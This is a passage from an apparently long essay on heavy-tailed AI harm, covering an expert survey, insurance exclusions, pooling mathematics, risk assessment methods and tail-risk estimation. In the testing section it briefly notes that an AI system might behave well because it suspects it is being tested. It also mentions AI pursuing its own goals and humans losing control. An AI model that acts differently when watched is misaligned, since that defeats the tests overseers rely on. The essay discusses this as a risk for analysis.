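or about one in 1,800, and every one of them comes from the small group. Someone who studied a few hundred incidents would probably see none and conclude that AI harm was bounded. Someone who fitted only the largest incidents would find an exponent of 0.74 and might apply it to reading tutors.

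## What experts, insurers and risk assessors assume

Loss records cover only the past, so anyone planning for the worst harms from AI has to rely partly on judgement. The evidence on what IT planners believe about the tail is indirect, but for AI there is more direct evidence from an expert survey, insurance contracts and the methods that developers and regulators use to assess risk.

### What 272 experts expect by 2030

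*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi survey, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. The survey ran from September to November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. Nearly half of those who named an employer worked at universities, and nine worked at leading AI companies.

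The survey covered 24 risks. For each one, experts divided 100 points among the five severity levels listed earlier to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", starts at a million deaths or a $100 billion loss and also includes harms such as a global collapse of democracy. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

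They did this twice, assuming first that companies and governments would add no new measures against AI risks, and then that they would take practical, cost-effective ones. These are the results for the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance of catastrophe, practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
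| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

With no new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 85 percent. Saeri and colleagues warn against this reading because the catastrophes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap, so an AI-designed bioweapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

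These experts don't assume a thin tail. However, they were asked about all the harm from a type of risk over five years, so their answers don't estimate how severe a single incident would be. Millions of small frauds could add up to $100 billion without any one of them being large. After pilot testing, the researchers raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from its original $10 billion because some risks already cause more damage than that every year.

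MIT FutureTech, which ran the survey, says experts were to use the most severe level when several kinds of harm were possible. A 20 percent chance of catastrophe therefore doesn't mean a 20 percent chance of a million deaths, because financial losses alone could reach the top level. Trout and colleagues, for example, put US losses from the attacks of 11 September 2001 at roughly $150 billion in today's money, which would be enough.

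The panel may also be more worried than AI experts in general. Of the 826 people the researchers invited directly or through colleagues, 163 completed the survey, and others volunteered through a public form. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do. They describe their results as broadly within an order of magnitude of those from forecasting platforms, but that could still mean 20 percent against 2 percent.

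### How disagreement makes a tail heavier

The panel's average would be 21.5 percent whether everyone gave about that figure or a quarter said 80 percent and the rest said 2 percent. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about the extreme outcomes, especially for risks with no historical precedent, such as AI systems pursuing their own goals.

Averaging such different views can produce a heavy tail that none of the experts expects. Suppose nine experts expect losses to follow an exponential distribution, which is not heavy-tailed, with an average of $1 billion, and a tenth expects one with an average of $50 billion. The panel's average chance of a loss above $100 billion is then about 1.4 percent, almost all from the tenth expert. Under a single exponential distribution with the same average, $5.9 billion, the chance would be about one in 23 million.

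With a large panel, the result can even be a power law. Let each expert's distribution be exponential with rate λ, and let λ vary across the panel according to a gamma distribution, a flexible distribution for positive quantities, with shape *k* and rate β. The panel's average chance of a loss above *x* is

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda x}\,\frac{\beta^k\lambda^{k-1}e^{-\beta\lambda}}{\Gamma(k)}\,d\lambda = \left(1+\frac{x}{\beta}\right)^{-k}$$

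For large *x* this is a power law with tail exponent *k*. If *k* were 1.3, the panel's tail would have the same exponent as IT overruns in the 2022 study, but chain reactions and shared faults would not be the cause. A real panel has a limited number of members, so its tail would eventually become exponential again, at losses far beyond what its most pessimistic member expects.

A government that can't tell which expert is right may still be wise to plan with the average of their forecasts. But part of the tail in that average comes from ignorance and would shrink if experts learned enough to agree, so the tail is weak evidence that AI harm itself is heavy-tailed.

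### What insurers cover and what they exclude

Trout and colleagues expect the worst losses from a single AI incident to keep growing. They expect private insurers to offer limited cover for catastrophes that cause less than $50 billion in losses, such as an outage at a major AI provider, and almost no cover for larger ones, such as AI-assisted bioterrorism or humans losing control of an AI system. For the larger risks, they suggest a mutual insurer owned by AI developers, catastrophe bonds (which pass losses on to investors) and government support.

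The line reflects how much insurers can pay rather than any change in the distribution of losses. The examples around it are also uncertain. Trout and colleagues put US losses from the CrowdStrike outage in the tens of billions of dollars, far above other estimates of $1.7 billion and $5.4 billion.

Many of these authors have a commercial interest in the subject. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI agents, and his co-authors include employees of the insurers QBE and Generali and the brokers Aon and Tysers. Companies that sell insurance gain if customers think a risk is serious and insurers think it is manageable, and the report argues both points. At least six of its authors, including Trout, also co-authored the Delphi study, so the two sources are not fully independent.

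The report contains some evidence that insurers underestimate AI risk. More than 90 percent of their exposure to AI agents is "silent", meaning that it comes from policies that don't mention AI and whose premiums don't account for it. Nearly half of the Lloyd's Market Association members surveyed thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while in a separate survey only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. But the two surveys had different respondents and different questions, and neither covered the size of the worst losses.

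Some insurers are now removing this silent cover. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using mostly public material. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, has published clauses for general liability policies that exclude losses arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has filed its own AI exclusion. Meanwhile, Munich Re has covered declining model performance since 2018, and Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company entered the market in 2025.

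An insurer may exclude AI losses without expecting a heavy tail. It may not have the claims data it needs to set a price. Verisk's wording excludes trivial losses as well as disasters, and an insurer could instead limit very large claims with an ordinary cap on payouts.

A cap is less useful when one fault affects thousands of customers, which seems to be insurers' main worry. Leung and colleagues consider the failure of a widely shared model the clearest new limit on what insurers can cover. They cite Kevin Kalinich of Aon, who told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one customer but could not readily price "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". Kalinich is also one of Trout's co-authors. Their report recommends excluding losses from failures at upstream AI providers, a much narrower response to the tail than excluding everything that involves AI.

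Better claims records would help, but they would soon be out of date. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months, or grows eightfold in a year. They therefore want insurers to set prices partly from regular tests of each system. They cite nuclear insurers as a precedent, because by the 1970s those insurers were pricing accidents with remarkable accuracy from very little data. But nuclear plants changed far more slowly than AI agents do.

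### Pooling a thousand risks

Insurance depends on pooling because an insurer with many independent customers can usually predict its average loss much better than any one customer can predict their own. If losses are normally distributed, the average of n independent losses has 1/√n times the spread of a single loss, so pooling 1,000 risks reduces the spread to 3.2 percent of that for a single risk.

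Under a power law, the average is very large mainly when one loss is enormous. For the average of *n* losses to exceed *x*, a single loss has to exceed about *nx*, and any of the *n* could be that loss:

$$P(\text{average} > x) \approx n\left(\frac{nx}{x_0}\right)^{-a} = n^{1-a}\left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{-a}$$

If we compare outcomes that are equally rare, the bad outcome for the average is therefore n^(1/a − 1) times as large as the bad outcome for a single risk. For 1,000 risks, this gives:

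| Distribution of each loss | Spread of the average, relative to one risk |
|---|---|
| Normal | 3.2% |
| Power law, tail exponent 1.3 | 20.3% |
| Power law, tail exponent 0.92 | 182% |
| Power law, tail exponent 0.9 | 215% |

The exponent of 1.3 comes from the 2022 study of IT overruns, 0.92 from Percival's summary of the later one, and 0.9 from malicious cyber losses in the Advisen database. At 1.3, pooling still works, but it would take about 3.2 million risks to match the benefit of pooling 1,000 under a normal distribution. At 0.92 or 0.9, pooling makes the outcome about twice as bad.

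Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, proved that if independent losses follow the same Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1 or below, their average is more likely than a single loss to exceed any given amount above the minimum, not just very large amounts. Members who share losses pay a smaller part of their own but also pay part of everyone else's, and the second effect is stronger. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion*, showed that sharing more evenly makes the result worse.

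The proof assumes that the insurer's losses have an infinite mean. If the insurer caps its payouts, at $10 million per claim for example, the mean is finite and pooling independent claims reduces its risk again. Customers or victims then bear any losses above the cap. Trout and colleagues write that diversification "breaks down entirely" when tails are sufficiently heavy, but for independent losses this is true only if cover is unlimited and the tail exponent is 1 or below.

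### Do AI assessors use thin-tailed methods?

IT planners who assume a bell curve effectively treat extreme overruns as impossible. AI assessments can hide the tail even when no one assumes a bell curve, often because they rely on averages. A benchmark score is usually the share of test tasks that a model completes correctly. Two models that each fail one task in a thousand get the same score, even if one gives a clumsy answer and the other deletes a company's database.

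Average severity scores in the Delphi survey don't capture differences in the chance of catastrophe. Experts gave dangerous capabilities and competition the same average severity, 3.49, but put the chance of catastrophe 4.9 percentage points higher for dangerous capabilities. If a catastrophe cost a trillion dollars, that difference would amount to $49 billion in expected losses.

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* plots each risk by its average severity and the chance that harm will be substantial or worse. In its example, the five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, have probabilities of 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5 percent, so the average severity is 2.55 and the chance of substantial harm or worse is 50 percent. A risk with probabilities of 20, 30, 25, 25 and 0 percent would appear at the same point, although it has no chance of catastrophe. The group's other charts show the full distributions,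 so this is a problem with the summary rather than the survey.

Risk matrices have a similar problem. Many organisations rate likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. An almost certain loss of $10,000 would score 5 × 1 = 5, and a 1 percent chance of losing $100 billion might score 1 × 5 = 5. The expected loss is about $10,000 in the first case and $1 billion in the second, roughly 100,000 times as much. Multiplying actual probabilities by actual amounts would avoid this error, as long as the mean is finite.

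The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. It doesn't specify how to combine them, so an assessor could use a crude matrix or a full distribution. The Act also has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which includes serious harms that can spread at scale. The law allows for heavy-tailed harms but doesn't require anyone to estimate the tail.

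Leading AI developers pay more explicit attention to extreme harm and do not assume a thin tail. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, addresses harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. However, Coggins and colleagues, whom Saeri and colleagues cite, concluded that the 2025 framework did not guarantee any measures to reduce risk.

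Benchmarks mostly measure everyday errors, and frontier safety policies focus on disasters costing hundreds of billions of dollars. This leaves a gap for mid-sized harms such as Robodebt, Horizon and the Dutch childcare benefits affair, which cost roughly $1 billion to $13 billion each. None of the three needed an advanced model, so a test for dangerous capabilities would not have stopped them.

### Testing for events too rare to see

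Even an assessor who looks for rare failures may not find any. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time and passes *N* independent tests. The chance of that is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-Np}$$

The probability of seeing no failures in *N* tests falls to 5 percent when *Np* = ln 20, or about 3, where *p* is the failure rate. So *N* tests without a failure show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/*N*. A million clean tests would be consistent with three failures per million uses, or 3,000 a day for a system that people use a billion times a day. The tests also don't measure how bad those failures would be.

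The formula assumes the tests resemble real use. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives several reasons why they may not. Users try things the testers never thought of, and attackers may search harder for weaknesses than testers did. An AI system might also behave well because it suspects it is being tested.

The centre, a research group that works on the theory of AI alignment, wants to estimate the chance of a catastrophic output without having to find an input that causes one. The idea is to study the structure of the model. In its example, an output is catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 different ways at once. If researchers could identify a feature inside the model that causes each one, and each feature were active 1 percent of the time, they could estimate the chance of a catastrophe as

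$$\left(\frac{1}{100}\right)^{20} = 10^{-40}$$

No amount of ordinary testing could confirm such a small probability. But the calculation assumes that the features are independent. If they were always active together, the chance would be 1 in 100. Insurers can also underestimate correlated failures by ignoring such links, so the method would need a reliable way to detect these links.

The centre proposes following the distribution of a network's internal values from layer to layer. The simplest version approximates each layer with a normal distribution that has the right averages and correlations. Another version breaks the values into separate features, but it favours those that explain typical behaviour. The centre acknowledges that a feature related to lethality could be almost useless for predicting ordinary outputs but essential for predicting a catastrophe.

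In its experiments at the time, these methods did not outperform importance sampling, in which researchers test more of the inputs likely to cause failure and then correct for that bias. The work explains the problem well but doesn't yet give developers a number they can rely on.

### Kolt's case and its limits

Noam Kolt, a legal scholar, argues in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2023) that AI policy neglects rare, society-wide disasters. Companies have little reason to prevent harm that is spread across society, because most of it falls on others. Kolt found that major proposals, including a draft of the EU's AI Act, mainly addressed immediate harms such as discrimination. He recommends acting before harm occurs, using several regulatory strategies that are unlikely to fail together, and including worst cases in cost-benefit analysis.

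The rules on systemic risk in the final version of the Act partly address this criticism. The argument about incentives still holds, and the Delphi panel's answers support it. The experts considered users and the public the most vulnerable to AI risks, but assigned developers and governments most of the responsibility for dealing with them.

One objection is that assuming a heavy tail can justify any precaution. If the expected loss is infinite, reducing its probability by even a millionth is worth an infinite amount, and so is banning the technology. The model therefore can't be used to distinguish sensible measures from absurd ones. Precautions also have drawbacks, and delaying a useful medical system could lead to many deaths.

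The average loss becomes finite once we set an upper limit on losses. Suppose an incident costs at least $1 million and its severity has a tail exponent of 0.92. If no loss can exceed $100 billion, the average is about $20 million. Raising the limit a hundredfold, to $10 trillion, increases the average to about $34 million. In either case, preventing such an incident would be worth a fairly ordinary sum. With an exponent of 0.5, however, the same change increases the average from about $630 million to $6.3 billion, so the objection still has some force when the tail is very heavy.

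Policymakers can also compare safety measures without using the mean loss. Chen, Embrechts and Wang point out that a percentile of the loss distribution is always finite, even when the mean is not. A regulator could ask, for example, how much a measure lowers the chance of a loss above $10 billion and what it costs. The answers would show which of two measures lowers that chance more for the same money, though not how much safety is worth.

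### Which IT remedies would work for AI

Flyvbjerg's best-known remedy for overruns is to base forecasts on the results of similar past projects instead of the details of the plan. A sponsor can then choose a budget that would have covered a given share of those projects. In the 2022 sample, 10.6 percent of projects cost more than double their budgets, and the tail exponent above that point was 1.3. A budget sufficient in 95 percent of cases would therefore have to be about 3.6 times the estimate, and one sufficient in 99 percent about 12 times. Few sponsors would approve that, so for the most extreme cases it makes more sense to limit the possible loss than to set aside money for it.

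Forecasting from past cases should work for robotaxis, which have a long record on similar roads. It would be much less reliable for AI agents, because nobody has a complete set of past losses and the agents keep changing. Fixing this would have to start with collecting the data. Trout and colleagues describe how US insurers and anaesthetists pooled confidential malpractice claims and used them to develop safer practices. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56 to 32 percent. Better equipment may explain part of the improvement, but the example shows that competitors can share information about their worst cases.

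The sponsor of an IT project pays for an overrun, but an AI developer may not be able to pay for a catastrophe. A company with $10 billion in assets that causes $100 billion of harm can lose at most a tenth of that amount, so it could estimate the risk of extreme harm correctly and still spend too little on safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes requiring leading developers to insure against catastrophic risks, preferably through a specialised insurer that would also inspect them. Insurance can make a company more careless, so the inspections would have to outweigh that effect. Trout discloses that he works for an AI insurer, but says that it did not fund the research.

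Modular design is harder to transfer to AI. Flyvbjerg recommends assembling construction and IT projects from separate, standard parts. In AI, the most widely used standard part is the model itself, so reusing it exposes many companies to the same fault. But it is still useful to keep the parts separate, for example by preventing one agent from passing unchecked instructions to others.

Limits on exposure are the easiest remedy to adopt because they don't require knowing the tail exponent. A company can restrict how much money an agent may spend, how many records it may change and how many customers receive an update at once. If an update harms one user in a thousand, releasing it to all 100 million users would harm 100,000 people, while a trial with 1 percent of them would harm 1,000. The trial helps only if the fault shows up before the full release and somebody is willing to act, whereas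 Robodebt's officials went ahead despite poor trial results.
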